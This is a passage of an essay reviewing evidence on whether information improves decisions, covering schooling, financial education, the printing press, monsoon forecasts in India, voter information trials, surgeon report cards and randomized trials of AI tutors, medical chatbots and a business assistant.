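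The effect of schooling on mortality seems to vary by place and time. Clark and Royer studied the British reforms of 1947 and 1972, which increased schooling more than most such laws, and found no fall in death rates. A Dutch reform of 1928 gave many children their first year of secondary school. Among men who reached 81, about half died in the next few years, and each extra year of schooling lowered that chance by 2.5 percentage points. A large Swedish study compared identical twins with each other and found that an extra year of education went with 4–5% lower mortality, but three Danish twin studies gave mixed results. Galama and colleagues think most of this variation is genuine. They theorize that extra schooling lengthens life if people learn something from it and employers pay them more for it, and otherwise does little.

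More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Life-cycle health effects of compulsory schooling*, a 2026 study of a German reform that added a year of schooling, found no clear benefit to health. It suggests this may be because the extra year did nothing for people's later mental abilities and perhaps little for their wages, though researchers disagree about the wages. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in an analysis that the English reforms brought little or no gain even in income, which contradicts what Banks and colleagues found for the 1972 reform. *The effects of parental education on male mortality* (Noghanibehambari, Amin and Fletcher, 2025) still describes the causal evidence as unclear.

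Smoking and obesity should be better tests of decision-making than age at death, because people have more control over them. Galama and colleagues found no convincing evidence that education reduces obesity. They found that school reforms reduced smoking only when the reforms changed pupils' type of school or classmates, not when they just kept pupils in school longer.

A more hopeful study, *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income* (2023), used records of 334,974 British volunteers to compare two natural experiments, the 1972 reform and the random inheritance of gene variants associated with longer schooling. Both gave broadly similar evidence that education lowers mortality and smoking. But education also seemed to make people drink more alcohol and take less moderate exercise. Galama and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. Education makes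 people richer, and richer people can afford more of everything they enjoy, including things that are bad for them. They also have more to lose by dying, which should outweigh the first effect for something as deadly as cigarettes but not for a glass of wine.

Health studies don't measure the other things a person can reasonably care about, so an educated person who drinks more may be choosing well by her own standards. A fall in smoking shows better decisions only if the smokers wanted to stop, as most American smokers say they do.

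### Money

Financial education is closer to what an AI adviser would provide, because it is mainly information about one kind of decision. Two large reviews seem to conflict on whether it works.

Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer pooled 201 studies in *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (2014). They found that teaching people about money explained only 0.1% of the variation in what people did with it. The effect was weaker still among people on low incomes, and it faded, so that even courses with many hours of teaching made almost no difference 20 months later. In *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (2022), Tim Kaiser and colleagues pooled 76 randomised trials with more than 160,000 participants and concluded that financial education does work, improving financial knowledge by about 0.2 standard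 deviations on average and behaviour by about 0.1.

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. The earlier estimate of 0.1% of the variation is equivalent to a gap of about 0.06 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups, though the percentage sounds smaller. The 2022 figure for behaviour is about 0.25% of the variation. If half of an untaught group would save money this year, between 52% and 53% of a taught group would do so by the earlier estimate, and 54% by the later one. A gain of that size can be well worth having if the course is cheap, but neither figure is evidence that ignorance is the main reason people don't save.

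The rest of the disagreement comes from the evidence available to each review. Fernandes and colleagues had little more than a dozen randomised trials, so they relied largely on non-randomised studies. Most of the trials in the later review, by Kaiser and colleagues, came out after theirs. That is a good reason to prefer the later estimate. Kaiser and colleagues also saw no sign of the rapid fading, but few of their trials followed people for long, so the earlier warning about how much of the effect remains after two years still deserves some weight.

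In both reviews, people's knowledge improved more than their behaviour. Kaiser and colleagues found an effect on knowledge twice as large as the effect on behaviour, so much of what people learned didn't change what they did. Saving more also counts as a success in these trials, though it isn't always the better choice. Someone with a large credit-card debt at 25% interest should usually pay it off before putting anything in a savings account.

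Fernandes and colleagues also looked at studies that measured what people knew about money and how they managed it. The link between the two was much stronger than in studies that taught people about money, but it shrank dramatically once the researchers allowed for traits such as the habit of planning ahead and the confidence to look for information. People who plan ahead tend to learn about pensions and also pay into them, but teaching pensions to people who don't plan ahead doesn't give them the habit.

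### What else a school supplies

This evidence is hard to use to predict what AI will do, because schools provide much more than knowledge. *Does educational mobility in mid-life affect mortality?*, a study of 1.3 million Swedes, lists other ways education may improve health, such as higher income, better working conditions, social recognition and a greater sense of control over life. An AI that answers questions doesn't directly provide any of these.

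The Perry Preschool Program, which gave intensive teaching to poor Black American children in the 1960s, improved their later lives without a lasting effect on their IQ or more years at school. The boys grew up less likely to smoke, and as adults the participants had more work, better pay and less involvement in crime. Galama and colleagues think the programme changed behaviour and motivation. The study included only about 100 children, all of them very disadvantaged, so we can't learn much from it about the average pupil.

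A trial in the Dominican Republic separates the possible causes more clearly. Jensen and Lleras-Muney told boys of about 14 how much more they could expect to earn if they went to high school. By 18, these boys were less likely to smoke than boys at other schools. They knew no more than the others about what cigarettes do to the body, and they were no more patient or cautious. But more of them were still at school, they worked less and so had less pocket money, and they spent less time with smokers. An AI could easily have given them the same information about wages, but it would have done little to reduce their smoking if there had been no school for them to go to.

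So the benefits of schooling probably overstate what information alone would do, but they could also understate it. Before the Surgeon General's report of 1964, educated Americans were more likely to smoke than other Americans. Galama and colleagues suggest that they had the money for cigarettes and hadn't been told about the danger, so their schooling didn't help them avoid smoking. Information can also change how people weigh a choice without any schooling. Perez-Truglia and Rubião used an AI interviewer to ask people about real decisions they were facing. Those who learned that income matters less for life satisfaction than they had thought then gave income less weight.

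School also teaches things long before people need them. A student taught about mortgages at 15 may have to remember the lesson until 35, and Fernandes and colleagues suspected that this delay was why financial education did so little. They recommended teaching people "just in time", when they face a decision. Unlike a classroom, an AI can do that for almost any decision. But people who ask an AI still have to recognise a bad answer, and they may need schooling to do that.

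## Whether better public information improves people's choices

A printed sheet, a broadcast or a text message can give millions of people a fact in the week they need it, which makes it more like an AI adviser than most school lessons are. The results vary enormously, so we can ask what the successful efforts had in common.

### The printing press

LeCun's favourite precedent for AI is the printing press. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that cheap books gave many more people a reason to learn to read and made everybody smarter. He credits the press with the Enlightenment, modern science and the American and French revolutions. But he concedes that it also led to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, because people read the Bible first and disagreed with their priests about it. He doesn't think anyone today would call its overall effect negative.

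Printing probably did help split the Church. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The wars that followed included the Thirty Years' War, which killed several million people, mostly through hunger and disease. LeCun may be right that hardly anyone regrets the press now, but a technology can leave several generations worse off even if it benefits humanity in the long run.

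In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), another economist, Jeremiah Dittmar, found that European cities that acquired a printing press before 1500 had been growing no faster than others until then, but grew about 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one. Printers may have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar also compared cities by their distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked. Cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects, and this comparison also pointed to a large effect. Dittmar thinks that printed handbooks of arithmetic and bookkeeping helped by teaching merchants to calculate interest, exchange rates and shares of a profit.

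That supports LeCun, because a merchant who can calculate interest makes better decisions about loans. But Dittmar measured population, and cities at that time grew mainly by attracting people from elsewhere, so other places must have lost some of what the printing cities gained. Economists have found no matching rise in income per person across whole countries.

Printers also sold books full of falsehoods. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, first printed in the 1480s, explained how to identify, interrogate and convict witches. European courts executed about 45,000 people for witchcraft, and many of the magistrates must have thought they were well informed. In *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (2024), Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao tracked 553 cities from 1400 to 1679. Cities were more likely to begin holding witch trials after printers nearby issued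 new editions of such manuals, and after neighbouring cities held trials. Printers may have reissued the manuals because people were already talking about witches, so the manuals may not fully explain the spread of trials.

The manuals were false, so the magistrates had gained no knowledge from them. The press made false books as cheap as true ones. A merchant who learned bad arithmetic would soon lose money and discover the mistake, but a magistrate who burned an innocent woman would not discover his, because her confession under torture seemed to prove the book right.

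For comparison, LeCun also says that the Ottoman Empire banned printing in Arabic for 200 years, partly to protect a powerful guild of scribes, and he sees a parallel with people who want AI regulated to protect their jobs. The historian Kathryn Schwartz examined the evidence for this ban in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017). Modern accounts cite decrees by two sultans, one in the 1480s and one in 1515, but nobody has produced either decree. The story goes back to European writers such as the French traveller André Thevet, who published his version in 1584. In 1588 a later sultan protected merchants who were importing printed Arabic books from Europe. In 1727 another sultan allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika to open a press in Istanbul, but only for non-religious works, which suggests some official caution.

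Müteferrika printed just 17 titles. If Schwartz is right to doubt the ban, many Ottoman readers may have been content with copyists' manuscripts. LeCun's comparison would then show little about what happens when a government forbids a technology, and more about what happens when people can get one but don't much want it.

### Forecasting the monsoon

Researchers can randomly assign who gets a weather forecast, which they can't do with a historical change like the printing press. Many Indian farmers, like the imaginary farmer described earlier, must pick a crop before they know when the rain will come. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) tested whether a forecast helps them in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, a study in the state of Telangana, where farmers depend on monsoon rains that usually begin in June.

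An early monsoon gives farmers a longer growing season. When it comes three weeks late, rice yields fall by about 2–3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2–8.6%. A farmer who expects early rain should therefore plant more land, and more cotton. But farmers' expectations of when the monsoon will arrive differ by up to four weeks, so many of them plant the wrong amount of land or the wrong mix of crops for the season they get.

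The researchers randomly chose 100 villages to receive a forecast, 50 to receive an offer of insurance against a late monsoon and 100 to receive neither, and followed about five farmers in each. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which uses climate data from the preceding months to predict the monsoon's arrival about 40 days ahead. Its forecasts had been correct to within a week in each of the previous ten years, and in about 73% of the years from 1965 to 2015. In May 2022, interviewers asked each farmer to divide ten beans among two-week periods according to how likely the monsoon seemed to arrive in each. They then told farmers in the forecast villages that the rain would probably start between 11 and 19 June, stop for ten days and become continuous after 29 June, and this forecast proved correct.

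When the interviewers returned in June, farmers in the comparison villages were wrong about the date by about ten days on average, and farmers in the forecast villages by a little over seven. So the farmers who received the forecast adjusted their beliefs but did not fully trust it, which is reasonable when a source is wrong about one year in four.

The forecast was for an average year, so it was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. The table compares farmers in the forecast villages with farmers in the comparison villages who had expected rain at a similar time. Its figures come from J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* and an earlier version of the paper, *The value of forecasts* (2025).

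| Expected monsoon | What the forecast meant | Land planted | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Bad news | 22% less | 31% less likely to add a new type of crop |
| Average | No news | No change | None |
| Late | Good news | 21% more | Spent 31% more on farming; about a third more likely to grow a cash crop such as cotton |

Burlig and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They had planned to compare two groups of farmers, but switched to three when they found that about 40% already expected the monsoon within the forecast dates. Other ways of dividing the farmers gave similar results.

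Farmers with the forecast were also slightly better off. Their households consumed 7% more food per person, and an overall index of welfare, which included savings and possessions, rose by 0.06 standard deviations. The rise in the index is small and only just large enough to distinguish from chance. But it is about four times the effect of emergency loans in another study and more than half the effect of a large irrigation scheme, and a forecast costs far less than either.

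Profits are harder to interpret because floods in July destroyed many crops. Among farmers who escaped the floods, those who got good news from the forecast made about $493 more than similar farmers without it, and those who got bad news made about $341 less, though both figures are imprecise. The forecast may have helped even the farmers who made less. They had planted less, and some may have turned to other business, although the evidence for the latter is weak.

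*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that one season's profits are the wrong test of a forecast's value. A cautious farmer might respond to a forecast by buying seed that survives drought but yields less. If the drought doesn't come, her profits fall, even though she was right to protect herself. The paper shows that if farmers understand a forecast correctly, it must be worth something to those who change their decisions because of it. That fits the idea that we should judge a decision by what the person could have known. But the result doesn't cover farmers who misunderstand a forecast. They also change their decisions, and for them the change may be a mistake.

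The trial also suggests that useful information may not spread by itself. Farmers were willing to pay only a little for the forecast, perhaps because they hoped to hear it from neighbours for free. But the researchers found no sign that the forecast had changed the expectations of other people in the same villages.

### The AI forecasts of 2025

New AI weather models can match conventional forecasting systems with a fraction of the computing power. The Potsdam forecast didn't come from these models, but in 2025 India's agriculture ministry used two of them to text forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The weekly messages gave the odds of the monsoon's local arrival up to four weeks ahead.

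*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how the project's researchers began by testing six AI models on the monsoon's local arrival date. They chose one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. But an AI model can be more accurate than historical dates alone and still be less accurate than a farmer's own estimate, because the farmer can see whether it has rained. Suppose the monsoon hasn't reached a particular part of southern India by 26 June. Based on historical dates alone, the chance that it will arrive in the next week is 9%, because in most years it would already have come. Given that it hasn't come, the chance is 42%.

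Aitken and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of what a sensible farmer would expect as the season went on, and tested whether the AI models could beat it. On their own, the AI models didn't always do so at longer range, and the Google model's forecasts were overconfident until the researchers corrected them. Blending both AI models with the statistical model gave better forecasts than any of the three alone.

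They measured accuracy partly with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the monsoon arrives in that week of June, the forecaster who gave it 42% scores (1 − 0.42)², or 0.34, and the one who gave it 9% scores 0.83. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the blend improved on the sensible farmer's score by about 15% for the week ahead and by less for each of the three weeks after that.

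The texts gave odds instead of a single date because farmers' circumstances differ. If there is a 30% chance that early rain will stop and the seedlings will die, a family that lives entirely off its land might wait, while a family with a son earning wages in the city might sow. A message saying only "don't expect the monsoon yet" would leave out the number both families need. This is an example of Blackwell's theorem, since anyone can derive a yes-or-no message from the odds but can't recover the odds from the message.

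The 2025 monsoon was hard to predict because it reached southern India early, leading most people to expect it early everywhere, and then stopped for nearly three weeks. The AI forecast predicted the pause, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, whose researchers led the work. The AI forecast's Brier score that year was about 20% better than that of a forecast based on historical dates alone.

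There is much less evidence about what farmers did with the texts. The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026) reports that 31–52% of farmers surveyed in two states changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. That would be a large share, but the surveys had no comparison group, and farmers adjust their plans every year. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* adds that the government's farm call centres carried out the interviews, and farmers may have wanted to be polite about a government service.

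*Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025) describes a better test in the state of Odisha. The state couldn't telephone everybody, so it randomly chose which areas would get recorded voice calls as well as texts. Researchers surveyed 1,007 farmers in the areas with calls and 1,051 in the areas without. PxD lists the experiment as complete but has posted no results. The results will show only what the calls added, because both groups could get the texts.

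Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who helps lead the project, says the forecasts probably earned farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spent. Text messages are so cheap that this could be true even if the average farmer gained very little. But his estimate is not independent, and the published results cover the forecasts' accuracy and what farmers reported, not their harvests.

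Governments and donors are already expanding AI weather forecasts, before harvest data are available. In May 2026 India's weather service launched its own AI forecasts for 3,196 local areas, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India*. In September the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to help bring such forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years. Expanding them seems a sensible bet, since the Telangana trial found modest benefits from a forecast that happened to be right, but someone should also measure what happens in a year when the forecast is wrong.

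### Telling voters about their politicians

Campaigners for better government have long hoped that voters would remove bad politicians if they knew what the politicians had done. Individual trials of this idea had produced mixed results, and researchers are more likely to publish trials that find an effect. So a network of political scientists planned seven trials together in six countries, in a project called Metaketa, and committed to publishing the combined result whatever it was.

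*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of six trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, which had two. A seventh, in India, would have told voters about politicians' criminal records, but it was not carried out. Within two months of an election, the researchers gave randomly chosen voters a flyer, text message or video about how their politicians compared with others. The information covered how active their representative was in the legislature in Benin, the misuse of municipal money in Mexico, and the quality of public services in Burkina Faso.

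Like the forecast in Telangana, the same fact can be good news to one voter and bad news to another, so in most of the trials the researchers first asked voters how well they thought the politician performed. If the truth was better than a voter had thought, it counted as good news and should have raised support for the politician, while a worse truth should have lowered it.

The information had no clear effect on support for the incumbent. Across 24,007 observations, good news raised the share of people voting for the incumbent by 0.62 percentage points and bad news raised it by 0.36 points, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The information also didn't affect whether people voted, and no single trial found a clear effect on their choice of candidate.

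Voters had plenty to learn, because their opinions of their politicians had almost no connection with the politicians' records (the correlation was 0.053). The trials were large enough that they would probably have detected the effect if the information had changed about five votes in a hundred. They can't rule out an effect of two or three votes in a hundred, which would decide some close elections. But anyone who thinks ignorance is what keeps bad politicians in office should have expected a much larger effect than that.

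One explanation is that voters read the facts but didn't change their minds about their politicians. In the project's book, *Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* (2019), the teams found little sign that the information changed voters' views of how honest or hard-working their politicians were. Voters may have distrusted a flyer from strangers, or may not have connected a line in a municipal budget with anything they cared about.

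*Norms versus Action* (2019), a study in Brazil by Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo, found that people said they would be much less likely to vote for an imaginary mayor whose accounts auditors had rejected. But when the researchers told voters that auditors had rejected their real mayor's accounts, it made no difference to their votes. The voters knew that corruption was wrong and that their mayor had a bad record, but in a real election they also had to think about jobs, clinics, family loyalties and whether the other candidate was any better.

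How voters received the information may also have mattered. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), an earlier study of Brazil by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, found that corrupt mayors lost votes when the government published audits before an election, especially in places with a local radio station. Unlike a flyer that a voter reads alone at home, a radio broadcast reaches many people at once, opponents can repeat it, and voters know that their neighbours have heard it. The Metaketa result is therefore good evidence against private leaflets but weaker evidence against informing the public in general.

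### Teenagers and surgeons

Even a very small amount of information can improve a choice if it bears directly on it. *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (2011), by the economist Pascaline Dupas, reports a trial in 328 Kenyan primary schools, which many pupils attend into their mid-teens. The official curriculum taught abstinence until marriage, but not that some partners were far more likely than others to have HIV. In one nearby city, about 4% of boys aged 15 to 19 had the virus, compared with about 32% of men in their thirties. Girls who didn't know these figures had some reason to prefer older men, who could offer them money and presents.

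In 71 of the schools, chosen at random, a visitor spent 40 minutes presenting the infection rates by age and sex and showing a short film about a girl and an older man. Over the following year, 28% fewer girls in those schools became pregnant than in the others, and pregnancies by men more than five years older fell by 61%. Dupas also tested training teachers to deliver the official curriculum, and found that it didn't reduce pregnancies.

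She used pregnancy as a sign of unprotected sex, so the trial doesn't directly show how many infections the lesson prevented. But pregnancy is much harder to misreport than behaviour. The girls' own accounts suggest that they switched from older men to boys their own age and used condoms more. The 40-minute lesson gave them a missing fact that mattered to them, rather than making them more virtuous or strong-willed. Choosing without such a fact is the kind of mistake LeCun has in mind.

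Accurate information can also do harm if the people it describes respond to it. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rate for heart bypass surgery. The idea was that patients would choose better surgeons and bad surgeons would improve. In New York, the official death rate after the operation fell sharply.

A surgeon can lower his death rate by operating better or by refusing the sickest patients. If 80 of his 100 patients have a 1% chance of dying in surgery and the other 20 have a 10% chance, he can expect 2.8 deaths from operating on them all. Turning away the 20 lowers his death rate from 2.8% to 1%. But if each of those 20 has a 20% chance of dying without the operation, four of them will probably die, and the expected total rises to 4.8. Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see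 risks that the form doesn't record.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested whether this happened in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They followed all elderly patients admitted to hospital with heart attacks, including those who never had surgery, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients than before. Sicker patients became more likely to reach the better hospitals, as the states had hoped, but on balance costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. In a 1996 survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania said they had become less willing to operate on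 severely ill patients.

### Why some information works

These cases differ in too many ways for anyone to prove which difference mattered. But some of the studies contain smaller comparisons that help.

Information has to be new to change what people do. The Telangana farmers who already expected an average monsoon did nothing differently after getting the forecast. But being new clearly isn't enough. The Metaketa voters knew far less about their politicians than the farmers knew about the rain, yet the information they received changed their choices less.

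Public information also has to help people choose between the options they are considering. A lesson that tells a Kenyan girl to have no boyfriend doesn't help her choose between two. Indian farmers had a similar problem before they received local forecasts. The official forecast that many of them heard was for Kerala, at the southern tip of the country, and Burlig and colleagues note that the monsoon's arrival there has almost no correlation with its arrival elsewhere. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) points out that the 2026 Kerala forecast was off by nine days, but even a perfect forecast would have been of little use to a farmer in Telangana. The Kerala forecast also comes only two weeks ahead, when she may already have bought her seed.

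Trust is more complicated, because people ought to trust a source only as far as it deserves. Farmers seem to be good at this. Rosenzweig and Udry's *Forecasting Profitability* found that Indian farmers responded more to the government's rainfall forecasts in areas where those forecasts were more accurate, and ignored them where they were useless. A farmer sees every year whether the forecast was right. The magistrate with his witch-hunting manual never found out whether it was right, and a voter may wait years for a result that many other things have influenced. People will probably learn how far to trust an AI about tomorrow's rain much faster than about a career or a war.

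Information improves people's choices only if they can act on it and have a reason to. Farmers control their own fields and eat what they grow, while voters each have one vote among thousands, may dislike every candidate, and get almost nothing in return for voting well. That difference could explain most of the gap between the Telangana and Metaketa results, even if farmers are no wiser than voters. AI can give nearly everybody newer, more specific and better-timed information, but it can't give voters better candidates to choose from.

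Finally, the effect of public information depends on whether anyone can benefit by changing what it measures. A forecast doesn't change when the monsoon arrives, but surgeons can improve their published results by choosing healthier patients. If millions of people ask AI which hospital, school or lender to use, those organisations will have even more reason to look good by whatever measure the AI relies on. Better measures would reduce the problem. A state could, for instance, score each hospital on all the heart-attack patients it admits, as Dranove and colleagues did, instead of only on those its surgeons agree to treat. Surgeons could then no longer improve the hospital's score by turning away dying patients.

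## What happens when people decide with an AI's help

Researchers can test the first two of the four steps directly by choosing at random who gets an AI, then measuring what people know and what they decide. Most of the trials finished so far used OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the models available in December 2026. When one of these trials has poor results, the cause may be a model that its maker has since replaced, or the way people use advice, which doesn't change with a new release.

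### Voters

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot to look up information relevant to their vote around the July 2024 general election. Many people worried that chatbots would misinform voters. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this in trials with 2,858 people, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*.

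In the first study, 1,147 people rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, picked at random, and rated all the statements again. Some used a search engine and others used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral). Ratings on the other two topics show how much people's answers change without any research.

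People came to believe more true information and less false information about the topics they researched. They gained almost exactly as much from a chatbot as from a search engine, whichever chatbot they used. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, and search users took about 20.

The other 1,711 people used GPT-4o. For some of them, the researchers told the model to support whatever the user already believed, or to argue for a randomly chosen side. These people ended up as well informed as those who used the ordinary version. That is reassuring, but GPT-4o persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories when other researchers instructed it to.

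The first step held in this trial, but everyone in it did some research, so it measures only what a chatbot adds for someone who would otherwise search the web. That advantage was about two minutes, which fits LeCun's own comparison of current models with libraries and search engines. The people with the most to gain are probably those who would never have searched, and a trial that pays everyone to look things up can't measure their gain. The trial's comparison of chatbots with web search is also dated, since search engines now show AI summaries and chatbots now search the web.

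### Pupils

A pupil who can solve an equation only while a chatbot is open has gained little usable knowledge. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, showed how easily a trial could miss this. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam without notes or AI.

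During practice, one group had only their notes and textbooks. A second group also had a plain chat window running GPT-4. The third had GPT-4 set up as a tutor. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, and told it to offer hints instead of answers.

| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice problems | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% better | 17% worse |
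| GPT-4 as a tutor | 127% better | About the same |

A school that looked only at the practice scores would have bought either product. Many pupils with the plain version just asked it for the answer, which it got wrong about half the time. The pupils who did worse in the exam didn't think they had learned less. A current model would rarely get school maths wrong, which would raise practice scores further, but copying a right answer gives a pupil no more practice than copying a wrong one. The tutor avoided the harm by leaving the work to the pupils. Those who used it did more than twice as well in practice but gained nothing measurable in the exam.

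Newer tutoring trials are more encouraging. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students at Harvard study one topic at home with a tutor built on GPT-4 and another in a class where they worked through problems together. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. But they took the tests right after each lesson, so we don't know how much they remembered later.

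Google and the British maths platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and sent about three-quarters with little or no change. Pupils who had this help solved 66% of problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had human tutors alone. With so few pupils, the true gap could easily be smaller or larger. It's still a good sign, because the pupils were solving new problems rather than repeating ones the AI had helped with.

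AI can teach, at least when it's designed to make learners do some of the thinking. But most people who ask a chatbot a question aren't using one designed that way.

### A sudden headache

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues used ten cases to test whether chatbots help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. In one case, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache at the cinema. He could go home to bed, but he might be bleeding around the brain and need emergency care.

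Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person might suspect. The researchers then asked 1,298 British adults to imagine being the patient, decide what to do, and name the conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

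The researchers also gave the cases straight to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | About 47% | No clear difference from the AI users |

Bean and colleagues report that people using their usual sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, that gives the 47% in the table. So the chatbots made people worse at recognising what might be wrong and no better at deciding what to do. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because many participants may have used the chatbot instead of searching.

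The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full case, but only 66% to 73% of the time in conversation with a person. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out part of the case. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, but the other nine never gave the model the missing information.

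The second loss was larger. A relevant condition appeared in about 70% of conversations, but only about a third of people included one in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they chose among the models' suggestions barely better than chance.

The models made this harder. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Some users also steered the conversation toward one explanation, with questions like "Could this be related to stress?" A woman with a tight chest who asks whether it might be heartburn will probably get an answer that focuses on heartburn rather than other possible causes.

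Participants were paid £2.25 to play patients. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that a script doesn't cover, and has much more reason to get the answer right. But real patients are also often frightened and in pain, which may make them worse at describing symptoms and weighing up possibilities. We can't tell from the trial which effect is bigger.

The study casts doubt on a cheaper way of testing medical chatbots, in which a second AI plays the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right action 57% of the time, much better than the human participants did. The cases where they did badly also weren't reliably the ones where people did badly. A company that relied on such a test would greatly overestimate how much its product helped the public.

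### Leaving out the important part

In law, too, people without training often can't tell which facts matter. For *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates in China read about real civil disputes for two minutes each. Then, from memory, they described the case to a legal assistant from the claimant's side and asked whether the claim would succeed. Both groups wrote about the same amount, but the law students included 87% of the details that experts considered central to the dispute, while the others included 68%. Sixteen students is a very small sample, but the result seems unlikely to be a fluke, since knowing which facts matter is much of what a law degree teaches.

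Doctors solved this problem long ago by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors read the referral letters of 80 new patients and took their histories. In 66 cases, the diagnosis they reached at that point matched the one they finally accepted. Patients aren't expected to volunteer the right symptoms in the right order. Users who leave out facts are making a mistake, but a good adviser can correct it by asking for what is missing.

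Models still seldom ask for clarification when they should. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested five models at 135 points in medical conversations, where each model could choose between asking for clarification and three other actions. Asking was the right choice at 37 of those points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, asked at 10 of the 37, and the other models asked at between zero and four. It looks like developers could train a model to ask when it should, and this would probably help users more than additional medical knowledge would.

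### Which advice to act on

People running a business know their own circumstances well, so leaving things out should be less of a problem for them. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis, David Holtz and colleagues, describes a trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as farms, restaurants and internet cafés. According to Columbia Business School, half got a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, built for Kenyan entrepreneurs. The other half got written business guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers tracked everyone's revenue and profits for about two and a half months.

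On average, the assistant made no clear difference. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those whose businesses were doing well may have done over 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Struggling owners were more likely to take generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and less likely to take suggestions that fitted their own business.

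Generic advice could do damage. Suppose a café sells 100 lunches a day at 200 shillings each, and each lunch costs 150 shillings to make. Its daily profit is 5,000 shillings. If the owner cuts the price to 180, she makes only 30 shillings on each lunch and has to sell 167 a day to make the same profit. Price cuts work for some businesses, so a chatbot isn't wrong to mention them, but the owner needs to know whether hers is one of those businesses.

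This is a problem for Andrew Ng's argument that AI will make expert help cheap for everyone. The rich man's physician not only lists possibilities but works out which one applies to him, and she hears about it if the treatment fails. The Kenyan assistant cost only a few dollars per person, but the owners had to rely on their own judgement, and those who most needed help had the least of it. "You need expertise as a complement to AI access," Holtz says. He also points to some evidence that human coaches can provide that expertise.

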